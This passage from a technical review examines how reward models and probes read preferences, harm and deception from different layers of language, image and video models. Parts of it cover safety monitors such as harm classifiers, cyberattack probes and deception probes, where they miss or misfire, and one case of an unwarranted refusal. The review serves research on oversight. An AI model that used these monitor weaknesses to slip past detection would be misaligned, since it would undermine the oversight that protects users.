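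This reward model, which uses the output of layer 31 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, ordered 94.4 per cent of pairs correctly on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 90.2 per cent on a set of adversarial prompts. It also scored 93.6 per cent on pairs built from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each. TruthfulQA is closer to a test of honesty than anything in RewardBench 2, and the model did about as well on it as on SafeRLHF without the top 11 layers.

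That score may overstate the model's ability. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and Liu and colleagues made about 2,500 pairs from them. If they split the data by pair and not by question, many of the test questions would also have appeared in training. The longer preprint, *SparseRM* (2025), describes some of the most useful features for this task. One concerns untrue remarks, which is encouraging, but others concern disagreement, or joking and pranks. A head that relies on those other features could learn to recognise the style of a myth or a joke without representing the relevant fact.

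SparseRM tests too few layers to trace how accuracy changes with depth, and wider probing studies of frozen language models do this better. For Gemma-2-9B, public autoencoders existed only for layers 9, 20 and 31, and layer 31 worked best. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, halfway up, had the best average. The experiments do help with one doubt about SARM, because Liu and colleagues also trained a head on the whole hidden state at layer 31, without the autoencoder. That head scored 94.7, 90.3 and 93.6 per cent on the three tests, so the preferences were readable at that depth without sparse features.

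### Video: eight blocks out of 40

People who build video generators have cut reward models at much lower layers. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. They work on a compressed form of the video, called a latent, and convert it to pixels only at the end. A reward model made from the generator's own layers can score the latent, even while it is noisy, and skip the compute-heavy conversion to pixels.

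Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, built a reward model on a truncated backbone for their training method, PRFL (process reward feedback learning). The backbone was Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator with 40 transformer blocks. They first froze it, averaged the hidden states at a given depth and trained a small classifier to separate videos with good motion from those with bad motion. The classifier was right 78.8 per cent of the time at every depth they tested, from block 8 to block 40. They concluded that information about motion is spread throughout the network, and kept only the first eight blocks.

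The scores could also be identical at every depth because the classifiers learned nothing and gave every video the more common label. Mi and colleagues don't report what proportion of the test videos were good, but another of their results provides an indirect check. They tested an existing reward model, VideoPhy, with the cut-off score that gave it the highest accuracy on the test set, and it reached 77.04 per cent. A cut-off below every score would label all the videos good, so its accuracy would equal the proportion that were good. If their search included such extreme cut-offs, that proportion was at most 77 per cent, so the classifiers had learned something. They may still have beaten a constant answer by only two points, which would make the identical scores weak evidence about depth.

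Retraining gives stronger evidence. Mi and colleagues trained the eight blocks along with the head on videos with varying amounts of noise, and accuracy rose to 85.46 per cent at the best noise level. They then improved how the head pools hidden states and trained versions with 8 to 40 blocks.

| Blocks kept | Average accuracy | Nearly clean videos | Very noisy videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.18 | 83.42 | 83.42 |
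| 16 | 85.51 | 84.95 | 84.69 |
| 24 | 85.25 | 83.93 | 85.20 |
| 32 | 84.03 | 80.36 | 85.20 |
| 40 (all) | 83.27 | 79.85 | 84.95 |

The full model has the lowest average accuracy, but it trails the best by only 2.2 points, or about nine videos in a test set of 400, so the exact order may be chance. There is no sign that removing four-fifths of the network did harm. On very noisy videos, every deeper version did slightly better than the one with eight blocks. On nearly clean videos, accuracy was highest with 16 blocks and fell below the eight-block figure only with 32 or 40. Mi and colleagues suggest that the deepest models are harder to train or that they overfit to fine visual detail.

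These accuracies come from a fixed set of videos made by one generator. On videos from two other generators, PRFL's reward model scored 74.4 per cent, while a version trained on those generators' videos scored 85.6. Mi and colleagues did not repeat this test at other depths, so it isn't clear whether a deeper model would transfer better. A generator trained against a reward model can also move away from the videos the reward model learned from. In *CoRe* (2026), optimising a generator against a fixed latent reward made it produce nearly static videos.

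### Images: accuracy that rises with depth

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator with 38 layers and about eight billion parameters, and trained a small head on one layer at a time to predict which of two images people preferred for a given prompt. On HPDv3, a dataset of such comparisons, accuracy rose from 58.71 per cent at the lowest layer (layer 0) to a peak of 71.98 per cent at layer 24, then declined in the last layers. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the lowest layer's margin over guessing was about 40 per cent of the best layer's.

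This was a probing experiment, and the finished DiT-Reward model isn't truncated. It combines layers 15, 23, 28 and 37, so it must run the whole backbone. This kind of head reached 72.3 per cent on HPDv3 with the backbone frozen, and 77.6 per cent when the backbone was trained too. A low layer that performs poorly in a frozen backbone might therefore improve considerably with training.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, DiNa-LRM, on the lower layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 layers. They adjusted those lower layers through small added weight matrices and compared four depths on four sets of human preferences.

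| Layers used | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.83 | 74.39 | 72.28 | 66.79 | 68.07 |
| 12 | 60.34 | 82.13 | 75.04 | 68.43 | 71.49 |
| 16 | 61.13 | 82.57 | 75.16 | 68.52 | 71.85 |
| 20 | 61.94 | 83.44 | 75.37 | 70.29 | 72.76 |

As in SARM, cutting below the midpoint causes the largest loss, but in DiNa-LRM every additional group of layers improves results on every test. The loss also depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. DiNa-LRM was trained on HPDv3 comparisons, and its 8-layer version keeps 88 per cent of the 20-layer version's margin over guessing on HPDv3, 83 per cent on GenAI-Bench, 74 per cent on ImageReward and 73 per cent on HPDv2. Testing on data similar to the training data may therefore understate what a truncated reward model has lost, which is also a reason to be cautious about PRFL's results.

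Truncation may also discard useful information from larger backbones. Versions of DiNa-LRM built on the first 19 layers of FLUX.1-Dev (12 billion parameters) and the first 16 of Z-Image-Turbo averaged 69.87 and 70.17 per cent, slightly less than the 12-layer version built on the much smaller Stable Diffusion model. Liu, Yang and colleagues suspect that larger generators spread the useful information over more layers or deeper ones. When Yang and colleagues used whole backbones, moving from the Medium to the Large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised accuracy on HPDv3 from 71.5 to 77.6 per cent. These results are only suggestive, because neither team searched for the best cut in the larger models.

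### Whether the kind of judgement explains the difference

Eight blocks were enough to judge motion in video, but eight layers were clearly too few to predict preferences between images. The hypothesis could explain this difference, because the video task was easier. Mi and colleagues' annotators rated whether movement was physically plausible and whether people and objects kept their shape, and the dataset included only videos that clearly passed both tests or clearly failed both. A bad video might show a melting face or an extra limb, which a network could detect without much further computation. A preference between two images can depend on composition, style and how well each image matches the prompt.

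The frozen probes don't resolve this. Mi and colleagues tested nothing below block 8, while much of the rise in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have happened in the lowest layers. The video probes were also given noisier inputs and labelled single videos, whereas the image probes compared pairs. The retrained models are better evidence, because PRFL's accuracies of 83 to 86 per cent are well above what a constant answer could plausibly score. PRFL shows no loss at a fifth of its backbone's depth, while DiNa-LRM loses nearly five points when cut from 20 layers to 8, a third of its backbone. The difference could still come from the backbones, since the video generator is about seven times larger and its first eight blocks may do more than the first eight layers of the image model.

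Separating these explanations would require testing the same truncated image model on different kinds of judgement, such as visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt, but the four preference datasets record only an overall preference for each pair. Liu, Yang and colleagues noticed that DiNa-LRM tends to score an attractive image with small departures from the prompt above a plainer one that follows it exactly. Truncation is unlikely to be the main cause, even if faithfulness is the harder judgement, because DiT-Reward uses its backbone's final layer and has a similar weakness. Late in training, a generator optimised against DiT-Reward followed prompts less closely than one optimised against HPSv3, a reward model built on a vision-language model.

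## Layer-by-layer readings of finished reward models

Researchers read the hidden states of finished reward models to find out what the lower layers do when every layer is kept. Retraining a cut backbone only shows what those layers can learn to do. One reading appears to conflict with the success of half-depth models, mostly because of what it measures. It seems to show that the judgement is made in the top tenth of the network.

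### The Reward Lens

Nadaf's Reward Lens takes the weight vector w from a finished scoring head and applies it to the last token's hidden state at every layer:

lens score at layer l = w·h_l + b

For a preference pair, the lens gap is the preferred response's lens score minus the rejected one's. Nadaf measures the half-gap depth, which is the first layer where this gap reaches half its final value, divided by the total number of layers. Suppose the gap is 0.3 after 8 layers, 0.8 after 16, 1.6 after 24, 3.2 after 29 and 6.0 after all 32. Half the final gap is 3.0, so the half-gap depth is 29/32, or about 0.91.

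Nadaf applied the lens to two 32-layer reward models, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. One was the Skywork model used as the full-depth comparison for SARM. The other, ArmoRM, has 19 scoring heads for separate objectives and a small network that weights them according to the prompt. It therefore has no single w, so Nadaf used the average of the 19. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the half-gap depth across pairs, and the average size of the final gap.

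| Category | Pairs | Skywork depth | Skywork final gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the gap typically appears only around layer 29, and the four categories differ by at most one layer. If harder judgements formed later, as the hypothesis predicts, correctness should trail safety by more than that. In ArmoRM, the order is the reverse of the predicted one, with correctness earliest.

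The ArmoRM order may be an artefact, though, because the half-gap depths rise in the same order as the final gaps, from correctness to safety. When the final gap is tiny, a chance fluctuation at a low layer can easily cross half of it, which would lower the average depth and widen the spread. The averaged w also differs from the weights that ArmoRM applies to any particular prompt.

### What a layer adds and what depends on it

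Nadaf also ranked the 64 attention and MLP parts by the size of their terms in the score, a method called attribution. In both models, the top-layer MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the MLPs just below it ranked in the top ten almost as often.

Activation patching is meant to capture both a part's direct contribution and its effect through later layers. Nadaf ran the preferred response through the model, replaced one part's output with its output for the rejected response, let the remaining layers run as usual and measured the change in score. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for only one pair in each of the three categories.

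The two methods picked out opposite ends of the network for Skywork's helpfulness pair. The table lists the top three parts under each method, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention in layers 11, 9 and 14. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two methods put the parts in the same order, and −1 would mean they put them in reverse order. The correlation averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, with individual pairs ranging from −0.445 to 0.125.

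Some disagreement is unsurprising, because every later layer depends on the output of the lowest layers. Nadaf adds that late parts are redundant, so others compensate when one changes. But redundancy can't explain why the late MLPs, including MLP 31, had almost no patching effect. Only the final Norm and the head come after MLP 31, so no other part can compensate for it. If MLP 31 contributed 5.60 to the gap between the responses, swapping its output should have lowered the score by roughly that much.

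The copying procedure is a more likely explanation. Nadaf copies outputs position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's last token, which is the only token the head reads, keeps its own MLP 31 output. The 5.60 may also describe only the preferred response's score, and MLP 31 may have added nearly as much to the rejected one.

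Position-by-position copying probably inflates the early effects too. The two responses have different words at the same position, so patching MLP 0 gives the model information about words that aren't there. An effect of 30 is almost five times the average helpfulness gap, so the patch did far more than make the preferred response resemble the rejected one. It may have left the later layers unable to process the response at all. That would show that the model depends on correct information about the words, not that its lowest layer measures helpfulness.

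The correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general, because they rest on one pair per category and the method has these problems. Patching, like attribution, can't estimate what a reward model would lose if its builder cut the upper layers and retrained the rest.

### Why a late reading doesn't mean a late judgement

Preference training fits w to the top layer's hidden state, so lower layers need not encode the same preference along the same direction. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and at layer 16 the preferred response's first entry is 2 higher than the rejected response's, while their second entries are equal. If w is (0, 1), the lens gap at layer 16 is zero. If layer 30 then copies the first entry into the second, the gap becomes 2. A new head with weights (1, 0) would already give a gap of 2 at layer 16.

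The half-gap threshold adds a further delay, because a reward model orders a pair correctly as soon as the gap has the right sign. In the numerical example above, the lens scores the preferred response higher after eight layers, but the gap doesn't reach the threshold until layer 29. Nadaf reports the depth at which the gap reaches the threshold, but not how often the sign is right at each layer. The lens also skips the final Norm at intermediate layers, though Nadaf found that applying it makes little difference to the depths.

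Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found this change of direction in a chat model, the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, they trained probes to predict which tasks the model would choose over others. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the model's measured preferences at layer 2, and the correlation peaked at about 0.83 near the middle of the network. But probes from the early layers pointed in directions nearly perpendicular to those from the later layers, and they transferred poorly. The direction settled only from about layer 26. A lens made from the late direction would therefore have found little of the preference information that probes trained on the early layers could detect.

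Choosing between tasks is different from scoring a response, and the early probes may have relied partly on the topic of each task. Still, the same experiments show that a probe can accurately read a preference from a layer without the model's choice depending much on what it reads there. When Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, they could move the model from almost never choosing a task to almost always choosing it. This worked best at layer 23, below the layer where the probe was most accurate, and stopped working above layer 35. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was even more accurate, but the same intervention barely changed the choices.

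The retrained models fit this account. Zhang and colleagues' 16-layer version of SARM scored about as well on RewardBench 2 as Skywork, where the lens shows half the gap only near layer 29. So the late reading can't mean that a preference judgement needs 29 layers. But SARM's lower layers adapted during training, so Skywork's own layer 16 may still lack the judgement. Settling that would require freezing Skywork, fitting a new head at each layer and comparing accuracy by category.

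### Preferences inside policy models

Researchers have also looked for preferences in the hidden states of policies, and they disagree about the best depth. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which introduces R2M, a method that gives a reward model access to the policy's hidden states. They took 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback and averaged each response's hidden states over its tokens at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then computed the cosine similarity for all 19,900 pairs of responses. Responses with the same label were more similar than responses with different labels, and the difference grew with depth.

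This sounds like evidence that lower layers lack the preference, but the measure can't show that. Let p be the average preferred state and q the average rejected one, after rescaling every state to length one. The expected similarity is (|p|² + |q|²)/2 for responses with the same label and p·q for responses with different labels. The difference between them is

(|p|² + |q|²)/2 − p·q = |p − q|²/2.

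This measure depends only on how far apart the two groups' averages are, but how well a head can separate the groups also depends on how much individual responses vary around those averages. A lower layer with closer averages but less variation could separate the groups just as well. Huang and colleagues found that preference accounts for more of the hidden state in deeper layers, which agrees with the lens but is equally compatible with successful truncation.

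Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, probed the difference between the last-token states of preferred and rejected responses in three models with three to four billion parameters. The preference signal was strongest in the early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model and its training. In the Llama and Qwen models, two of the six training methods made preferences harder for the probe to detect, and two made them easier. The best layer for a probe may therefore reflect how a model was trained as much as what its architecture allows.

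*Alignment is Localized* (2025) gives a more exact location, layer 8 in a network with layers numbered 0 to 15. Patching had its largest effect there, and a regression relating each layer's activations to the gain in reward gave a non-zero coefficient only to that layer. But the experiment used a small dataset and one pair of models. The regression method, LASSO, also tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the rest, so layer 8 may stand for a group of neighbouring layers.

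Probe results like these can also be wrong by a wide margin. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) first reported that a small evaluator could pick the preferred reply 95.2 per cent of the time using the internal states of a model that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. After corrections, the evaluator's accuracy was about 65 per cent, and a linear probe's was about 61 per cent. One error in an intermediate version came from cutting off the ends of long conversations. This removed the final replies, the only part where the two conversations in a pair differed, and left 7.7 per cent of the test pairs identical.

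### Safety features at four depths

Better evidence about depth comes from a study of reward models that looked specifically at safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on Llama-3.2 backbones with one and three billion parameters, using about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states three-quarters of the way up and looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses. For each feature i, they computed

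s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C),

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are its total activity on preferred and rejected responses, and C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how closely the top features related to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that it rated highest.

The researchers tested these features by using them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe responses, reversing the labels on those pairs and training a new reward model. If the features track safety, reversing a few labels chosen this way should damage the new model's safety judgements without affecting its other judgements. With 5 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell from 92.3 to 71.8 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3 per cent. Reversing the same number of labels at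 random left safety accuracy almost unchanged.

They repeated the test on the smaller, 16-layer model, using features from four depths. The table shows the model's safety accuracy after retraining. A lower number means the features were better at finding the pairs that teach safety.

| Source of features | 0.5% reversed | 1% reversed | 2.5% reversed | 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 84.6 | 80.1 |
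| Layer 8 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 78.7 | 73.5 |
| Layer 12 | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| Layer 16 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 76.4 | 63.4 |
| Random choice of pairs | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 |

Features from a quarter of the way up the model already identify safety-related pairs far better than chance. Midpoint features do nearly as well as layer 12 features, while top-layer features do better at high reversal rates but worse at low ones. This resembles the early recovery of Safety in SARM. Here the reward model kept all its layers, so the lower ones had not adapted to truncation.

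The features mostly respond to danger visible in the text, such as insults, hacking and explicit refusals. One feature responds to refusals to give illegal guidance. In one pair, the preferred response explains how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the rejected response refuses. Shi and colleagues' safety score for that pair is strongly negative (−3.94) because the refusal activates the feature, even though the annotators thought the refusal was unwarranted. A low layer that detects refusals may still be unable to judge when one is appropriate, so these results provide little evidence about subtle harm.

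In a small causal test, multiplying the activity of one safety feature by five raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs but by only 0.02 on 20 chat pairs.

### Six dimensions at the top layer

Even a full-depth reward model may not hold every judgement in a form that a linear classifier can read. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark MRMBench to test this in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze existing reward models and trained a linear classifier on the top layer's hidden state for each of six preference dimensions. The easier version of the benchmark has two labels per dimension, such as harmful and harmless, and the harder version adds an intermediate label.

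The benchmark shows how unevenly a full-depth model represents different judgements, though it doesn't compare layers. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average in the main comparison. The table compares its accuracy with that of a much smaller model, RM-Gemma-2B.

| Dimension | GPM 8B, two labels | RM-Gemma-2B, two labels | GPM 8B, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 54.5 | 87.3 |
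| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 74.5 | 51.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 90.9 | 59.6 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 63.0 |

In the two-label version, five models score exactly 90.9 on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2 on verbosity. The simplest explanation is that the classifiers gave every response the more common label, as the video classifiers may also have done. RM-Gemma-2B's scores may all come from such constant guesses. If so, harmlessness is the only dimension on which the 8B model clearly beats a constant guess in this version.

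The harder version seems more informative. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. On every dimension, reward models with higher three-label scores tended to produce better policies, with correlations above 0.8. In this version too, no reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. Huo and colleagues suggest this may be because preference data is concentrated on only some of the dimensions.

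For correctness, the dimension closest to honesty, the 8B model with all 32 layers got just over half of the three-label cases right. A truncated model that did badly on the same test might have lost little from truncation, because correctness may have been hard for a linear head to read even in the full model.

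## Probes for harm, honesty and correctness at different depths

Huo and colleagues' classifiers use only the top layer. Tracing how a judgement develops requires probing the same frozen network at several depths. If the hypothesis is right, probes for overt harm should already do well in low layers, while probes for honesty and correctness should keep improving until higher up. In published results, probe performance on harm and correctness barely changes with depth, and the pattern for honesty varies with the kind of lie. In several cases, though, a probe could succeed by detecting something other than the property it was meant to test.

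### What a probe shows

A probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information correlated with a label from a network's hidden states, but not that the network uses that information. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a finding by Galeone and colleagues that the direction representing a model's recognition of a subject was perpendicular to the one for its refusal to answer questions about it. Similarly, in the paper's own experiments, success at detecting deception in the hidden states and success at controlling it did not go together.

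This gap matters less for truncation than for understanding a finished model, because a new head at the truncation point can use any information there that helps it predict preferences, even if the removed layers never used it.

A bigger problem for comparing depths is that a probe may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the label. Suppose every harmful text in a dataset is a command and every harmless one is a question. A probe could separate them by grammar, which even the lowest layers can encode, so its flat accuracy curve across depths would reflect grammar rather than harm.

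Many researchers report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example, such as a lie, higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

### Overt harm in the lower layers

In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of how well harm can be detected at different depths. They cut several models at each layer in turn, kept the remaining layers frozen and trained a linear classifier on the output, a method they called Layer Enhanced Classification. The table gives the method's best F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. Two of the models are versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained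 to detect unsafe content.

| Model | Layers kept | Safe or unsafe | 7 categories | 17 categories | 66 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 5 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| | 12 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | 24 (all) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| | 16 (all) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
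| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | 12 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| | 32 (all) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On the safe-or-unsafe task, the middle layers score at most 0.02 higher than the last layer. Part of that margin may be luck, because Sawtell and colleagues picked the best layer using the same test set they used to report accuracy. They also chose the lowest layer in each group because it did about as well as the full model, so the table doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall.

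Depth may help somewhat when the categories are finer. In the smaller Llama Guard, going from 4 layers to 16 doesn't change the score on the safe-or-unsafe task, but raises it by 0.04 with 17 categories and 0.03 with 66. The larger Llama Guard shows no such gain, although its shallowest reported version already has nine layers.

All 2,500 unsafe texts in the dataset came from SALAD, a collection of harmful prompts, and all 2,500 safe ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A classifier could therefore score well on the simple task by recognising the style of each collection, without detecting any harm.

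In another task from the same experiments, the classifier had to detect user messages that tried to override a chatbot's instructions, which should require comparing the message with the instructions. It scored 0.96 with a single layer of the Qwen model and 0.98 with 12, so it was probably recognising typical wording. More layers did reduce the training data needed to pass GPT-4o's score of 0.92, from 900 examples with one layer to 55 with 12.

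Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from harmful requests, then evaluated them on held-out examples from the same two collections and on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of examples each probe classified correctly.

| Model | Same collections: first, middle, last layer | AdvBench: first, middle, last layer |
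|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2, 99.7, 99.6 | 24.0, 38.4, 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9, 99.6, 99.5 | 23.3, 31.7, 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1, 99.9, 99.6 | 32.5, 46.0, 43.4 |

Every probe missed more than half of the harmful requests in AdvBench. In all three models, though, the middle-layer probe caught 8 to 14 percentage points more than the first-layer probe, a wider gap than on the familiar datasets. Wang and colleagues still conclude that depth makes no real difference, since all the layers fail in the same way. DiNa-LRM's image results showed a similar pattern to the AdvBench gap, with the shallowest version losing the most on tests unlike its training data.

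To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on the last layer still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests, the probes correctly classified at least 83 per cent of them as harmless in every case. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

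But when Wang and colleagues asked the same three models whether each request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time. The models could apparently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes hadn't found that distinction in the states produced by reading a request alone. Adding a question to the prompt changes what the layers compute, and retraining the backbone for a reward model can also change it.

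### Harm detectors in use

AI companies now use probes to screen conversations, which gives the companies a reason to test probes on harder cases. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used hidden states that the main model had already computed to detect requests for help with biological weapons. It compared two kinds of detector against separate classifiers built from smaller models.

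The first kind was a linear probe. The best ones added almost no compute, and performed better than a classifier that used about 2 per cent as much compute as the main model but worse than one that used about 9 per cent. A probe that averaged hidden states over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6 per cent. One of the better probes scored every token and took the highest running average, so that a long harmless passage couldn't dilute a short harmful one. Another read the last token of an added question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. How a detector combines tokens can therefore matter a great deal, whatever its depth.

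The other kind of detector kept the main model's lower layers frozen and retrained only its final layers. Retraining a single layer was enough to match a separate classifier that used about 25 per cent as much compute as the main model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers produced no clear improvement. This shows that the frozen layers supplied most of what the detector needed, but every version still used the whole network, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing layers. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that linear probes still performed well right up to the final layer.

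Anthropic's next version classifies the user's prompt and the model's response together, because some responses seem harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the concatenated hidden states of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of test exchanges aimed at obtaining harmful information, nearly matching a classifier built from a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

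This is the clearest sign in the harm results that no single layer contains all the useful information. A probe on several layers can combine cues that form at different depths, so this result isn't evidence for the upper layers in particular. A truncated reward model could also combine cues from its remaining layers, although the usual scoring head uses only the last one.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier, so it may have relied more on subject matter. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a similar probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 per cent. The probe was used there to rule out easy cases, which is less demanding than judging difficult ones.

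Google DeepMind's tests come closest to measuring harm that depends on context. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some test conversations began innocently and became malicious over several turns, while others developed similarly but stayed legitimate. The table compares the probe they selected with two Gemini models prompted to do the same task. The false alarms in the table are on legitimate security questions, which are much harder to classify correctly than ordinary traffic.

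| Detector | Short requests: missed | Short requests: false alarms | Several turns: missed | Several turns: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 8.6% | 6.7% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 14.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 6.7% | 20.9% | 13.1% |

Counting only misses is misleading because a detector can avoid them by flagging almost everything. One simpler probe missed only 5.4 per cent of the malicious conversations but also flagged 75.4 per cent of the legitimate ones. Adding the two error rates gives a fairer comparison. The selected probe's total rises from about 15 points on short requests to 38 on longer conversations, while the totals for the two prompted models rise from about 23 to 33 or 34.

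The probe did better than the prompted models when harm was visible in a single request, but not when it emerged from context. That fits the hypothesis, but depth is only one possible cause. The prompted models also had instructions for the task, and Kramár and colleagues didn't compare layers here. The false-alarm rates for longer conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a very small test set. A depth curve for harm that emerges from context would be much more informative than another one for overt harm.

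### Truth, belief and deception

Honesty is harder to probe because it can refer to whether a statement is true, whether it matches what the model believes, or whether it is intended to mislead, since even true statements can be chosen to mislead. Researchers usually take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing pushes it towards another.

Most deception probes read the hidden states of the model that is lying, and those states may encode its beliefs and intentions. The probes may therefore detect deception that a standard reward model could not detect from the text alone.

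*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) showed that a classifier could use a model's hidden states to predict whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark then studied the geometry of these states, looking for directions that separate true from false statements. Bürger and colleagues found that linear probes often fail when the wording changes from affirmative to negative, because they can treat "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" alike. Boxo and colleagues (2025) reported that deception probes performed close to chance in early layers, best in the middle layers and worse again towards the top.

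Moustafa and colleagues tested how well such probes transfer. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 examples from a general collection of honest and deceptive responses, using hidden states either 20 or 66 per cent of the way up Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and tested it on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained a fresh probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This probe used the hidden state after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The table gives AUROC at the two depths.

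| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, 20% | Transferred probe, 66% | Fresh probe, 20% | Fresh probe, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

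The transferred probe did better at the deeper layer on two kinds of lie and much worse on a third. On the fourth, it ranked lies more honest than truthful answers at both depths. Reversing its scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, so the hidden states differed between lies and truthful answers, but in the opposite direction to what the probe had learned. This may be because a denial of dangerous knowledge resembles the cautious, honest responses in the training data.

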